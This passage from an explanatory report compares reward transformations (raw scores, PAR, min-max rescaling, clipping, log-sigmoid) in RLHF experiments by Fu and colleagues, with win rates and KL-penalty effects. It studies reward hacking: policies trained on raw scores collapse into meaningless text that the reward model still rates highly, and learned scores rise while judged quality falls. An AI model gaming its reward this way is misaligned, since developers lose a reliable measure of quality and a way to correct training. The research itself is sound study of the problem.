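| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

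The policy trained on raw scores collapsed. For example, when asked for presentation slides about chips in aerospace, it responded with a meaningless string of technical and celestial words.

Most of the difference between the raw score and PAR may come from scale. Rescaling with the minimum and maximum reached 67.0%, though it only changes the units, apart from the drift in the two running values. Fu and colleagues kept the KL coefficient at 0.005, so shrinking the scores to a range of 1 made the penalty relatively stronger. Standardizing also changes only the units, but it leaves the scores at least twice as wide as min-max rescaling does, because a standard deviation is at most half the range. In a separate test, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate on raw scores. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues didn't tune the penalty for each method, so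 the table can't show how much PAR's curved shape adds.

Clipping failed even though it bounds the reward, probably because its limits move with the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores.

PAR's bound does little to constrain the optimal policy at such a low penalty. If the reference response scores 0 in the example with the worthless response, PAR gives the good response a reward of 0.73 and the worthless one 0.998. Dividing the difference by 0.005 gives about 53, and exp(53) easily outweighs the worthless response's initial rarity, so a policy trained for long enough would still end up producing it. PAR slows this down because the reward is nearly flat where the scores are extreme. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that PAR had little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint but kept quality high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. In a second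 pass over the data, PAR's win rate held up while that of minimum-maximum rescaling declined.

The scores became less reliable when the gap between them was large. The predicted probability that a response would beat the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 80%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4, but the relationship weakened beyond that.

GRPO provides a further test because its division removes any common scale. Fu and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness data, this time with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With raw scores, the learned score kept rising while the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. An inflated scale can't explain that decline. With PAR, the win rate fell only to about 62%, so changing the relative gaps between scores reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. The benefit depended on the model. With Qwen3-4B, neither version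 collapsed, and raw scores ended slightly ahead, at 84% against 81% for PAR.
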